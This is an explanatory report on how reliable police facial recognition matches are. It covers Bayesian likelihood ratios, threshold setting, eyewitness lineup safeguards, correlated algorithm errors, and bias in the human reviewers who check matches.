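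The average search returns 10 strangers and 0.45 culprits, so a candidate picked at random from the results is the culprit with probability 0.45/10.45, or about 4 percent. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Before the search, each person in the database has a 1 in 20 million chance of being the culprit. A match has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 divided by one in a million, or 900,000, which raises the odds to 0.045 to 1, a probability of about 4 percent.

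The top candidate on the list is more likely to be the culprit than one picked at random. But even if the software always ranked the culprit first when it found him, the top candidate would be right only 45 percent of the time, because the culprit is missing from the results of the other searches. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) says that an accurate search should return nobody above the threshold when the person is not in the database. With these numbers, only about one in 22,000 such searches would return nobody.

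A stricter threshold would make each candidate more likely to be the culprit. If it cut the false match rate to 1 in 100 million and the chance of finding a culprit who is in the database to 70 percent, the average search would return 0.35 culprits and 0.1 strangers, so 78 percent of the candidates returned would be the culprit. Narrowing the search can help about as much. If a detective had good reason to think the culprit was local and searched only 100,000 people from the area, with a 30 percent chance that the culprit was among them, the figure at the original threshold would be 73 percent. This gain depends on the detective's reason being sound.

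### Turning a score into a likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of 5,070 applies to all alerts scoring 55 or higher taken together, not to the weakest of them. The National Physical Laboratory's counts also give a rough ratio for each range of scores, which is the share of listed people's passes that score in that range divided by the share of everyone else's passes that do.

| Match score | Listed people | People not listed, 18,000 images | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a correct match at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 |
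|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 50 | 2.1% | 0.068% | About 30 | 3% |
| 50 to 55 | 2.4% | 0.035% | About 70 | 6% |
| 55 to 60 | 2.6% | 0.013% | About 200 | 17% |
| 60 to 63 | 3.6% | 0.005% | About 700 | 42% |
| 63 and above | 83.1% | None seen | At least 1,100 | At least 53% |

At this base rate, an alert above 55 is on average 84 percent likely to be right, but one scoring 57 is only about 17 percent likely to be. These are rough estimates, because the one for the 55 to 60 range is based on five false alerts and the one for 60 to 63 on two. For the minimum in the last row, the independent trials are the 401 volunteers, not their 3,988 passes.

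Forensic scientists do the same thing in finer detail when they compare voices or faces for a court. They score many pairs of samples known to come from the same person and many known to come from different people. The samples should resemble those in the case, with the same kind of camera, lighting and angle. They fit a smooth curve to each set of scores and read off the height of each curve at the score in the case. The ratio of the two heights is the likelihood ratio. They then test the method on new pairs, combining each likelihood ratio with the base rate to get a probability. If the method is well calibrated, nine in ten of the pairs given a 90 percent probability will come from the same person.

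A calibration can fail when conditions change. Under a calibration based on the Corsight test, which used face-on photographs of the volunteers, a score of 75 would have counted as very strong evidence. But Essex's side-view photograph of a missing child produced a false alert with that score.

Poor conditions don't always make a score weaker evidence of a match. In Chelmsford the software missed half the listed people, so a larger share of them must have scored below 55 than in the laboratory's test. A score of 52 might therefore be better evidence of a match in Chelmsford than in the laboratory, provided that strangers' scores had not risen. Only scores from people in Chelmsford whose identities were known could show whether it was.

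The calibration must also reflect who the person might be if the match is wrong. In February 2024, police near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after the system matched him with his brother, who was on bail. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. A false alert rate measured on strangers is a poor guide to how often the system confuses brothers, who look more alike and may well use the same station. If a relative is a serious possibility, the likelihood ratio should be calculated from pairs of relatives, and it will be much lower.

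### Choosing a threshold for a required probability

Someone who has settled on a required probability *p* for an action can work back to a match threshold:

1. Estimate the base rate *b* from earlier deployments in similar places with a similar watchlist. Use the low end of the plausible range.
2. Calculate the likelihood ratio that the action needs, which is *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)/*b*.
3. Test the system on known people in the conditions of use, and calculate the likelihood ratio for each range of scores. Where errors are few, use the highest false alert rate that the test cannot rule out.
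4. Set the threshold at the bottom of the lowest range that reaches the needed ratio, provided that every higher range reaches it too.
5. Check how many listed people the system would still recognize, and how many wrong people it would flag in a year.

This example uses a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a watchlist of 18,000 images and the likelihood ratios in the last table. The required probability that the match is correct is 9 percent for asking someone a question, 50 percent for stopping them and 91 percent for detaining them. Asking a question needs a likelihood ratio of about 100, so the threshold should be 55. A stop needs a ratio of about 1,000, which only scores of 63 and above reach. Detention needs about 10,000, and the test can't show that any threshold achieves that.

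A larger test might show that a match meets a required probability of 99 percent. The likelihood ratio would have to be about 99,000, which at 83 percent recognition means a false alert rate below 1 in 119,000. To demonstrate that rate with a watchlist ten times the normal size, testers would need about 36,000 different people and no false alerts. Police records can supply data on that many people if someone verifies their identities. But the Met's deployment table contains no match scores, so it can't show how reliable an alert with a score just above 0.64 is.

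Sometimes a larger test wouldn't help either. If 1 alert in 200 comes from a record with the wrong person's photograph attached, those alerts will score as high as correct ones, and no threshold can raise the probability above 99.5 percent. If the wanted person has left the country, every alert for him is wrong at any threshold.

When no threshold makes it probable enough that a match is the right person, a force can correct its records, limit the watchlist to people likely to be nearby, or look for evidence that doesn't depend on the face. Until one of these raises the probability enough, an alert can justify only a milder action, such as asking the person a question.

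## Confirming a match with independent evidence

When a match is too weak to act on, an officer can look for more evidence that it is right. New evidence helps only to the extent that it would have come out differently if the match were wrong. Psychologists have studied one common check, the police lineup, for about fifty years, and their experiments help explain why lineups so often supported false matches in the wrongful arrests.

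### A test with known wrong answers

In a photo lineup, a witness looks for the culprit among photographs of the suspect and several fillers, who are people police know to be innocent. Lineups usually have six photographs in the United States and nine in the United Kingdom, according to the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025). If police showed only the suspect, a witness who said yes might have recognized him, or she might have guessed or assumed that police had the right man. With five fillers, a witness who purely guesses will pick a filler five times in six. *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?* describes that mistake as relatively harmless because the filler is in no danger of arrest. Picking an innocent suspect is dangerous because police already suspect him.

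Witnesses in real cases often pick fillers. In *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (2026), the psychologist Ryan Fitzgerald reports a filler-pick rate of 24 percent from field studies of 6,734 lineups. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera reviewed the research for Robert Williams's lawsuit against Detroit. Her *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues* (2023) states that among nearly 17,000 witnesses, almost 40 percent of those who picked anyone picked a filler. Her figure excludes witnesses who picked nobody, which explains much of the difference.

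A laboratory experiment can show how strong a witness's choice is as evidence, because the researchers know who the culprit is. Ayala, Smith and Wells showed 6,230 people a mock crime online, from simulated distances of 10 to 210 feet, and then a six-person lineup. Wixted and Mickes reprint the counts in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (2025). The table applies Bayes' rule to the counts from lineups that showed all six photographs at once, starting with a match that was 20 or 4 percent likely to be right before the lineup.

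| What the witness did | When the suspect was guilty | When he was innocent | Likelihood ratio | After a 20% match | After a 4% match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked him, high confidence | 29.8% | 0.7% | 46 | 92% | 66% |
| Picked him, medium confidence | 15.8% | 1.4% | 11 | 73% | 31% |
| Picked him, low confidence | 18.8% | 4.7% | 4 | 50% | 14% |
| Picked a filler | 15.2% | 33.7% | 0.45 | 10% | 2% |
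| Picked nobody | 20.4% | 59.5% | 0.34 | 8% | 1% |

Across all confidence levels, witnesses picked the suspect 64 percent of the time when the suspect was guilty and about 7 percent of the time when the suspect was innocent, a likelihood ratio of a little under 10. A witness who picks a filler or nobody (the last two rows) has given evidence that the match is wrong, and an officer who dismisses the lineup as inconclusive ignores that evidence.

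The experiment didn't designate anyone in the lineup as the innocent suspect, so the figures for innocent suspects assume that such a person would attract a sixth of the wrong choices, like anyone else in the lineup. A suspect whom software has picked because he resembles the culprit will probably attract far more.

### The safeguards and the experiments behind them

Before police put a suspect in a lineup, they should have evidence linking him to that particular crime. Wells, Yang and Smalarz (2015), cited by Kovera, call this the most effective way to reduce mistaken identifications. It raises the share of lineups that contain the culprit, which makes the suspect more likely to be guilty before the witness chooses anyone. In the table, the same confident choice raises the probability that a match is correct from 20 percent to 92 percent, but from 4 percent to only 66 percent. Katzman and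 Kovera (2022) found that officers often overestimate how likely a suspect is to be guilty when little evidence connects him to the crime.

A year later, Katzman and Kovera argued that weak evidence also helps explain why mistaken identifications convict so many innocent Black people. They concluded that how little evidence police have before they put a Black suspect in front of a witness is probably a bigger cause than witnesses' better recognition of faces of their own race. In a review of 39 papers, the ratio of correct to incorrect identifications was more than 2.2 times as high for own-race faces. Software that produces more false matches for Black faces would make the problem worse by putting more innocent Black people into lineups.

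A face match alone should not count as the required evidence. Before the lineup, a candidate found by searching millions of photographs may have a 4 percent chance or less of being the person sought. Police usually hold the lineup because they have no other evidence.

The fillers in a lineup have to be plausible. In Uriah Courtney's case, the witnesses described a man with a goatee, but only two of the five fillers had any facial hair. Both witnesses picked Courtney, who served eight years of a life sentence before DNA cleared him. *Unfair Lineups Make Witnesses More Likely to Confuse Innocent and Guilty Suspects* compared three fair kinds of lineup with one that let a distinctive suspect stand out, with 8,925 participants. The unfair lineup made participants more willing to pick the suspect and worse at telling innocent suspects from guilty ones.

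Police can test a lineup by asking people who didn't see the crime to pick out the suspect using only the witness's description. If they can, the fillers don't match the description well enough. A lineup should also contain only one suspect. If police filled a lineup with the top six candidates from a face search, everyone in it would be a suspect, and the witness couldn't pick anyone already known to be innocent.

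The officer who runs a lineup should not know which photograph shows the suspect. In an experiment by Greathouse and Kovera (2009), a witness's choice of the suspect was twice as strong evidence if the participant running the lineup didn't know who the suspect was. Participants who knew seemed to steer witnesses away from fillers and towards the suspect, yet neither they nor their witnesses reported more pressure than the others did. If a match has a 20 percent chance of being right, a choice with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise that to 71 percent, but a choice with half that ratio would raise it only to 56 percent. After a face search, anyone who has seen the result should stay out of the room during the lineup. A small department can put the photographs in folders and shuffle them, or use a laptop whose screen the officer can't see.

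**Warning a witness that the culprit may be absent** makes clear that picking nobody can be the right answer. Malpass and Devine (1981) staged an act of vandalism in a lecture and later showed some of the students lineups without the vandal. Of those whose instructions implied that he was there, 78 percent picked someone, compared with 33 percent of those who were warned that he might not be. Quinlivan and colleagues (2012) found that telling witnesses beforehand that the culprit would be in the lineup largely cancelled the effect of this warning and made them more confident in their mistakes. Telling a witness "The software found him, and we need you to confirm it" does the same. The woman who picked Robert Williams knew before she saw the lineup that software had produced a suspect.

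**The witness's confidence** has to go on record immediately, because it changes. Courtney's victim first called his photograph "most similar" and put her confidence at 60 percent, but at the trial she was sure. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, describe experiments in which a remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect" raised the confidence of mistaken witnesses by about one standard deviation. The remark also changed their memory of how confident they had been before hearing it. Telling a witness that the software chose the same man would probably have a similar effect. The time a witness takes to choose is also worth recording. In the studies Kovera reviews, the cutoff that best separated quick, mostly accurate choices from slow, less accurate ones was never above 36 seconds, while the choice of Robert Williams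 took seven minutes.

**Testing a witness only once on each suspect** matters because the first test changes the witness's memory. Jennifer Thompson hesitated for nearly five minutes over a set of photographs before saying of Ronald Cotton, "I think this is the guy." His face was already familiar when she then saw him in a live lineup, and by the trial in 1985 she was certain. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA cleared him. If a detective shows a witness the photograph from a face search first, a later lineup is no longer a good test of whether the witness recognizes the suspect from the crime.

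### How far to trust a confident witness

Courts have grown sceptical of confident witnesses, partly because of cases like Cotton's, but Wixted and Wells think this is the wrong lesson. They argue that when police follow the safeguards and record confidence at the first test, a confident choice of the suspect is highly accurate and a hesitant one should be treated as a warning. If the court had looked at Thompson's first answer, it would have seen how weak the identification was.

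The best evidence from real crimes comes from robbery investigations in Houston. In 2016 Wixted and colleagues analysed 348 lineups run by officers who did not know which person was the suspect. Highly confident witnesses picked the suspect 71 times and a filler 17 times, while those with low confidence picked the suspect 15 times and a filler 54 times.

Nobody knew which suspects were guilty, but the filler choices can be used to estimate how many of the chosen suspects were innocent. In a fair lineup, witnesses should choose an innocent suspect about as often as any one of the five fillers. They confidently chose fillers 17 times, which implies at most three or four confident choices of innocent suspects, so at least 95 percent of the 71 confident choices of suspects were probably right. By the same reasoning, up to 11 of the 15 low-confidence choices of suspects could have been wrong.

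The filler choices also give a minimum for the number of guilty suspects. Witnesses chose the suspect 114 times and fillers 104 times, or about 21 times per filler position. The remaining 93 or so choices of the suspect must have been of guilty people, which is 27 percent of the lineups. Using a statistical model that also allows for guilty suspects whom witnesses missed, the researchers estimated the share at 35 percent. On that estimate, almost two-thirds of the suspects in these Houston police lineups were innocent. The same model gives an accuracy for confident choices of about 97 percent if half the suspects are guilty, and about 95 percent if 35 percent are.

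Researchers have tested the model on experiments where they knew which suspects were guilty. The Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science can now tell us how many innocent suspects are in police lineups* describes how Cohen and colleagues (2020) pooled 13 experiments, with 10,137 decisions, and compared the model's estimate with the real share of guilty suspects. Wixted and Mickes did the same with the online experiment. The model estimated 45 percent when the real share was 50 percent, and 60 percent when it was 61 percent. But Cohen and colleagues found that the estimates are accurate only if the lineups are fair.

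Sauer, Palmer and Brewer (2019) warn of pitfalls in using a witness's confidence to judge an individual identification, and Berkowitz and colleagues (2022) warn against relying on it too heavily. One concern is that a confident witness may have had a poor view of the culprit. When Giacona and colleagues reanalysed the Houston lineups, witnesses who had seen the culprit well picked the suspect in 87 percent of their confident choices, compared with only 71 percent for witnesses who had a poor view. In an experiment by Lockamyeir and colleagues, confident choices of a suspect were only 63 percent accurate when the culprit had been 20 metres away.

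Wixted and Mickes reply that the 63 percent comes from just 19 confident choices among 1,194 people. Most witnesses with a poor view know it and don't claim to be sure. They add that police can discard a confident choice of a filler, so the relevant error rate is how often a confident choice of the *suspect* is wrong. In the online experiment, lineups with filler rates like those in Houston had accuracies of 98 percent for a good view and 96 percent for a poor one. The reply is convincing on this point, because some of the lower accuracy figures count wrong choices of fillers and of suspects together. Wixted and Mickes accept that it does not settle what happens when the view is extremely poor.

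The two sides disagree less about face matches than it seems. Wixted and Wells say that police who use a surveillance image to find a suspect are almost certain to find someone who looks like the culprit, and that a witness may then wrongly identify that person with high confidence. So even the strongest defenders of confident witnesses do not apply the 95 percent figure to a suspect found this way, unless police choose the lineup's fillers with equal care.

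### A stricter witness is not a better one

Researchers have also argued for decades about whether to show the photographs all at once or one at a time. Showing them one at a time long seemed better because witnesses appeared to pick fewer innocent people. But a witness who is more reluctant to choose will pick fewer innocent people and fewer culprits, without being any better at telling them apart. Raising a match threshold in software likewise reduces both false and correct matches without making the software better at distinguishing people.

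Researchers now separate the two effects with a measure called *d′*, the number of standard deviations between the average strength of memory for guilty faces and for innocent ones. In Houston it was 2.93 for photographs shown together and 2.03 for photographs shown one by one. In the online experiment the figures were 1.96 and 1.69. Wixted and Mickes conclude that showing the photographs together is better. Not every experiment finds a difference, but they say that whenever *d′* has differed significantly, it has been higher for photographs shown together.

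An extra check makes the remaining matches more likely to be right only if it rejects a larger share of the false matches than of the true ones. If a second reviewer rejects half of each, the remaining matches are no more likely to be right than before.

### Why a lineup built on a match misleads

Bayes' rule allows an officer to multiply likelihood ratios from two pieces of evidence, as long as the second ratio takes the first piece into account:

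odds after both = odds before × ratio for the match × ratio for the lineup, given the match

The last ratio is

P(witness picks him | right person, already matched) / P(witness picks him | wrong person, already matched)

A witness may be more likely to pick an innocent suspect out of a lineup if software selected him. An ordinary innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers in the lineup do, but one whom software has selected from millions of faces may look more like the culprit than anyone the witness has ever met.

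Among 100 people whose matches are each 20 percent likely to be right, about 20 would be culprits and 80 would not. Suppose witnesses pick a culprit 60 percent of the time.

| | Culprits picked | Innocent people picked | Probability that a person picked is the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair lineup, ratio of 10 | 12 of 20 | About 5 of 80 | 71% |
| Lookalike among ordinary fillers, ratio of 2 | 12 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 33% |

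In the second row, two of every three people picked are innocent. A detective who assumes that the lineup was fair will think the match is 71 percent likely to be correct, when the true figure is 33 percent. If witnesses picked the lookalike as often as the real culprit, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 20 percent, however sure the witnesses were.

The ratio of 2 is only an illustration. In an experiment by Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, people picked innocent lookalikes more often after larger searches, which supports the direction of the effect. The experiment tested only lineups without the culprit, so it can't provide a ratio.

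A second witness may add little. Fitzgerald describes how one victim wrongly identified Thomas Haynesworth on the street and four more then picked him from lineups. Five witnesses misidentified Kirk Bloodsworth. Kovera reports that in 32 percent of the DNA exonerations involving mistaken identification, more than one witness had picked the same innocent person. If each witness in the lookalike lineup had an independent likelihood ratio of 2, two of them would raise the probability of a match from 20 percent to 50 percent. The true figure would be lower, because a face that fooled the first witness is likely to fool the second.

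Better fillers can partly fix this problem. The National Academies repeat the usual advice to choose fillers who fit the witness's description. When police found the suspect through a surveillance image, however, Wixted and Wells recommend fillers who resemble the image as closely as the suspect does. The obvious place to find them is further down the same list of candidates, provided police can first establish that each one is innocent, for instance because he was in prison on the day of the crime. Such a lineup is also harder for the witness. If she picked the culprit 40 percent of the time and an innocent lookalike 8 percent of the time, the ratio would be 5, and her picking the suspect would raise the probability that the match is correct from 20 to 56 percent.

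Using software to choose fillers can also make the problem worse. A Bristol master's thesis, *Is eyewitness memory better when a Face Recognition System selects the lineup* (2025), compares how well software and people find fillers who fit the description but otherwise look unlike the suspect. Such fillers make a real culprit easier to spot, which is useful when police suspect someone for reasons unrelated to his face. But when the suspect comes from a face search, they would leave an innocent lookalike as the only person in the lineup who resembles the culprit.

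A witness can still be useful after a face search if police ask about things the software didn't use, such as height, build, voice or a tattoo. Police should take this description before the witness learns about the match, and compare it with the candidate before considering a lineup. Several of the people wrongly arrested would not have matched such a description.

### Why two algorithms share errors

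Two vendors' programs can make the same errors when they run on the same image, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Both work with the same blur, shadow and missing detail. Their developers trained them for the same purpose and may have used many of the same photographs. Both have difficulty telling twins and close relatives apart. If someone has attached the wrong name to a photograph in the database, both programs can match the face correctly and still return the wrong name.

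In the earlier example of a search through 10 million photographs, a candidate above the threshold had about a 4 percent chance of being the culprit. Suppose a second algorithm recognizes the right person 90 percent of the time and matches two random strangers one time in a million. If its errors were independent of the first algorithm's, its agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 900,000 and make the match practically certain. But the candidate isn't a random stranger, because the first algorithm has already found a resemblance. If the second algorithm repeats one in ten of the first one's false matches, the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the probability rises only to about 29 percent.

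The figure of one in ten is invented, but a tester could measure the real one by collecting a large set of the first algorithm's false matches, on people whose identities are known, and counting how many the second algorithm repeats. Until someone has done this for the two products and the kind of image in question, multiplying their separate error rates gives a meaningless number. The test should include relatives, because an average over strangers would hide the cases in which the two algorithms are most likely to make the same mistake.

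### Ranking the confirmations

Whether evidence is independent depends on how the suspicion began. Fitzgerald separates leads that come from a person's appearance, such as a face search or a sketch, from those that do not. After the Madrid train bombings, investigators matched a fingerprint from the case to Brandon Mayfield, but it belonged to Ouhnane Daoud. That error did not make Mayfield any more likely to look like Daoud, so a witness who had seen the bomber could have been a good check on the fingerprint. A second fingerprint examiner would have been a weaker check because the two men's prints were similar.

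When it began with a face, the order from most to least independent is roughly this:

| Confirmation | How it could be wrong together with the match |
|---|---|
| Location records from phones, bank cards or work | Hardly at all, though someone else may have had the phone or card |
| Fingerprints | Hardly at all, since even identical twins have different prints |
| DNA | Relatives share some of it, and identical twins nearly all |
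| Identity documents | A wrong record, a stolen identity, or an officer who checks only the photograph |
| A different image of the culprit | The same lookalike, though not the same blur or shadow |
| A witness's choice from a lineup | The same lookalike |
| A second algorithm on the same image | The same lookalike and the same flaws in the image |
| Another look at the same two photographs | All of these |

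The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which writes standards for people who compare faces, makes a similar recommendation in draft guidance. Fitzgerald reports that the group tells police to corroborate a face search with other evidence, and not to rely on an eyewitness identification alone as corroboration.

Independent evidence can still be weak. Location records are at the top because they have nothing to do with a person's face, but they are better at clearing people than at confirming a match. Suppose that a match stands at 33 percent after a lookalike lineup, and that a bank record shows the man's card was used in a town 600 miles away at the time of the crime. If such a record would exist for half of innocent people from that town, but for only one culprit in 50, because he had lent someone his card, the probability drops to 2 percent. A record that puts him near the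 scene would strengthen the match considerably if he lived far away, but almost not at all if he lived around the corner, because it would then very likely exist whether or not he was the culprit.

Fingerprints and DNA can raise the probability much further if the culprit left them. A fingerprint on a forged cheque is strong evidence, but one on the door of a shop the suspect visits every week is not. Suppose police would find a matching print on the cheque for 80 percent of culprits and one innocent person in 1,000. Finding a match would then raise the probability that the suspect is the culprit from 20 percent to 99.5 percent.

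The officer at the station needs to know whether the man in front of him is the person in the record, so where the man was last month doesn't help. If the record includes fingerprints, the officer can compare them with a portable scanner. Otherwise he can ask for a name and date of birth. He should ask "What's your name?" rather than "Are you Daniel Reed?", because a frightened or confused person may say yes to the second question but is unlikely to come up with the right name by chance. A man who gives the right name and birth date without prompting is very probably the person on the watchlist. A different name is weaker evidence because the man may be lying, but a bank card and a work pass in that name would make it much more likely that the match is false.

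## Human review that can stop a wrong action

Before an officer acts on an alert, someone usually compares the two photographs to judge whether they show the same person. OSAC's guidance requires this review for live recognition, and many police policies rely on it after a database search. The review is weak as independent confirmation, but it takes little time and may be the last chance to stop a wrong action, so it matters how many false matches reviewers catch.

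### How well people match unfamiliar faces

Most people can recognize a friend in a blurred photograph, so it is easy to overestimate how well they identify strangers. Up to 20 percent of judgments about strangers are wrong even when the photographs are sharp and evenly lit (Fysh and Bindemann, *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, 2018). Professional experience doesn't necessarily help. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed someone else.

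Reviewing the results of a database search is even harder. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, showed people a passport applicant's photo and the eight faces that commercial software had ranked as most similar among more than a million. Half the lists included an older photo of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find it or say that it wasn't there. Students were right 48 percent of the time, and so were passport staff who checked such lists every day. Seven specialist examiners were right 69 percent of the time, mainly because they chose the wrong person less often.

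The software makes this task difficult by picking out lookalikes from a huge database. Old photographs make it worse, and the adults' two pictures were almost ten years apart on average. (The mugshot that led Detroit police to Porcha Woodruff was eight years old, according to Yuen (2024), in *Face Matching Lineups*.)

Forensic examiners, who train to compare faces feature by feature, and super-recognizers, who have exceptional natural ability, do much better than average at matching faces. Towler, Dunn and colleagues gave both groups 20 difficult pairs of photographs from an international test for forensic scientists (*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, 2023). The last column of the table shows how often a participant would rate two photographs of the same person as more alike than two photographs of different people. Guessing would score 50 percent.

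| Group | Correct on lists of eight candidates | Score on the forensic test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 48% | 76% |
| Passport staff | 48% | Not tested |
| Super-recognizers | 76% | 88% |
| Forensic examiners | 69% | 91% |
| Ten face recognition algorithms | Not tested | 88% |
| Teams in forensic laboratories | Not tested | 97% |

The differences between super-recognizers, examiners and algorithms are small enough to be due to chance. In an earlier NIST study by Phillips and colleagues (2018), the three groups were also about equally accurate, scoring from 83 to 96 percent.

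Examiners and super-recognizers make different kinds of mistakes, though. Nearly a third of the super-recognizers' errors were confident judgments that two different people were the same person, and examiners made no errors of that kind. Examiners answered "inconclusive" 9 percent of the time, while super-recognizers almost never did. But examiners reported spending almost nine hours on the 20 pairs, compared with about one hour for super-recognizers. In another test that allowed only two seconds to look, examiners did no better than students.

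Towler and colleagues therefore recommend super-recognizers for urgent work such as watching a crowd, where further investigation can quickly correct a false match, and examiners where an error could be permanent. That makes sense if an officer will ask the man for his name, but if a barrier locks or a robot grabs him as soon as the reviewer agrees, he is harmed before anyone investigates.

A force can't identify its good reviewers by seniority. In the passport study, individual staff scored between 20 and 85 percent, and years of service made no difference. Fitzgerald cites a 2018 study by Heyer and colleagues in which people who made up to ten comparisons a day had an error rate of 24 percent, compared with 10 percent for those who made more than fifty. Frequent practice may help, or better reviewers may get more of the work. Either way, a short test is the cheapest way to find good reviewers.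 *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers* reports that super-recognizers in London's Metropolitan Police averaged 90 percent on one hard test, while students averaged 74 percent.

### How scores and criminal records affect the comparison

Search software often shows a reviewer more than faces, such as a match score or a candidate's criminal record. The score can lead to automation bias, and the record can lead to contextual bias, where irrelevant information changes a judgment. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested both biases with 149 people recruited online.

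Each participant did two tasks, both of which involved comparing a security camera image from a real investigation with three candidates, lookalikes the researchers had found on the internet. One task showed match scores of 98, 90 and 84 for the candidates, and the other showed short biographies. The researchers assigned the scores and biographies at random, so neither indicated who the culprit was. Participants rated each candidate's similarity to the culprit from 1 to 7, then chose one of them or "none of them".

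| Detail shown with the candidate | Average similarity rating | Share of all choices in that task |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison when the crime happened | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

People rated a face as more like the culprit's when it had a higher score, but they weren't more likely to choose it. A criminal record affected both the ratings and the choices. People chose the man with the record about half the time, though the evidence that biographies changed the similarity ratings was weaker and only marginal overall.

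All the candidates were presumably innocent, so the right answer was always "none of them". Yet 74 percent of participants chose someone in the task with scores, and 57 percent did in the task with biographies. Twenty-two people chose the man who was in prison at the time of the robbery. They may have noticed the word "prison" and missed that being there gave him an alibi.

The study's participants had no training, and most failed an attention check. The culprit was never among the candidates, so the results can't show how often biased reviewers would miss him. The faces were all white in the task with scores and all Black in the task with biographies, and most participants were white. It is therefore unclear whether a story influences people more than a number does, or whether participants were easier to influence when judging faces of another race.

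The lack of training matters less than it might seem. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report, which found that only 5 percent of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. Real searches also return closer lookalikes than these candidates, and bias tends to be stronger when comparisons are difficult.

A criminal record may be relevant, because a man who has robbed before may be more likely to be the robber. But it belongs in the estimate of how likely he was to be the culprit before anyone compared the faces, because it counts twice if it also makes his face look more similar.

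### What happens when reviewers see the system's answer

Experts can be influenced this way too. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which Dror and colleagues (2012) searched a fingerprint database and shuffled the results before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print came first, and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured the effect for faces. Without a label, people wrongly judged 19 percent of pairs showing two different people to be the same person. This rose to 25 percent when the pairs were labeled as the same person and fell to 17 percent when they were labeled as different people. It made no difference whether the label supposedly came from a computer or another person. The labels changed how much similarity people required before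 answering "same", much as changing a match threshold does, but did not make them measurably worse at telling faces apart. The influence is stronger when faces are harder to compare, as Barragan, Howard and colleagues found with masked faces in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022).

Reviewers who commit to an answer before seeing the system's may still abandon a correct answer when the system is wrong. In Hua, Hancock and Carragher's *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), 129 people recorded their own answer to each pair of faces before seeing the answer of a simulated system that was right 92 percent of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65 to 79 percent after they saw the system's answer, still well below the system's own accuracy. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by between 31 and 45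 percent, depending on how long they had seen the faces, because they abandoned correct answers. They did this on a third of the pairs for which they had called their first answer a guess, and on 7 percent of those for which they had been definite.

Warnings don't solve the problem either. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, had each participant use one system described as 95 percent accurate and another described as 70 percent accurate. Both were actually the same system, which was right about 93 percent of the time. The lower figure made people somewhat better at resisting wrong advice, but wrong advice still hurt their accuracy. They also report that Fysh and Bindemann's participants used a system's answers even when told to ignore them.

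Reviewers also become less reliable when false matches are rare. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite an experiment in which people missed a quarter of mismatched pairs when mismatches made up half the test, but nearly half when they made up a tenth. In London, about one alert in 200 was false in the year to September 2025. An operator there could work for weeks without seeing a false alert. Better software makes false alerts rarer, so it may also make reviewers less able to catch those that remain.

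### Combining separate judgments

People and algorithms can do better together than either does alone if neither sees the other's answer first. Towler and colleagues averaged the separate ratings of experts and algorithms on the forensic test, and the combinations scored between 92 and 99 percent. Averaging the ratings of two or three human experts also raised scores, to about the level of the laboratory teams. Averaging the ratings of several algorithms added little, probably because their developers had trained them in similar ways.

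When two faces belonged to different people, the more similar the algorithms rated them, the less similar the human participants tended to rate them. If that were also true of false matches in police work, reviewers would be well placed to catch them. But Mueller and colleagues cite other research in which people tended to struggle with the same pairs as the software. The wrongful arrests don't show which pattern holds in police work, because they include only cases in which the reviewers failed. To find out, a police force would have to test its reviewers on its own system's false matches.

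### A procedure for reviewing a match

The experiments suggest a procedure like this:

1. Someone other than the reviewer removes the score, the ranking, the name and any criminal record, and checks that the image is good enough to compare.
2. The reviewer compares the faces, knowing that the match may be false, and records "same", "different" or "cannot tell".
3. A second reviewer does the same without knowing the first one's answer.
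4. The action goes ahead only if both answer "same". Any other answer stops it, as does no answer in the time allowed.
5. Whoever decides on the action then considers the score, the alibi and the other evidence.

Stewart and Kukucka would let reviewers see the score after they have recorded an answer, as long as the system logs any change to it. Hua's results are a reason to be stricter. A reviewer who has answered "different" should not be able to change it to "same" just because the score is high. The score already counts towards the probability that the match is correct, so letting it influence the reviewer as well adds little.

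Even with the score hidden, a reviewer who sees only alerts knows before looking that the system has reported a match. The force can make "different" a realistic answer again by mixing in pairs it knows show different people. For a candidate list, Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding similar-looking people who had died before the crime.

They also suggest showing candidates one at a time, so that a reviewer doesn't just choose the best match in the group. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, imitated the Italian police system, which returns 50 candidates for each search. They found that when the right person was absent, participants made fewer false identifications if they saw several faces together rather than one at a time. But the participants had first memorized the target face, which makes the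 task more like a witness's than a reviewer's. Neither layout has a clear advantage until someone tests both with trained reviewers.

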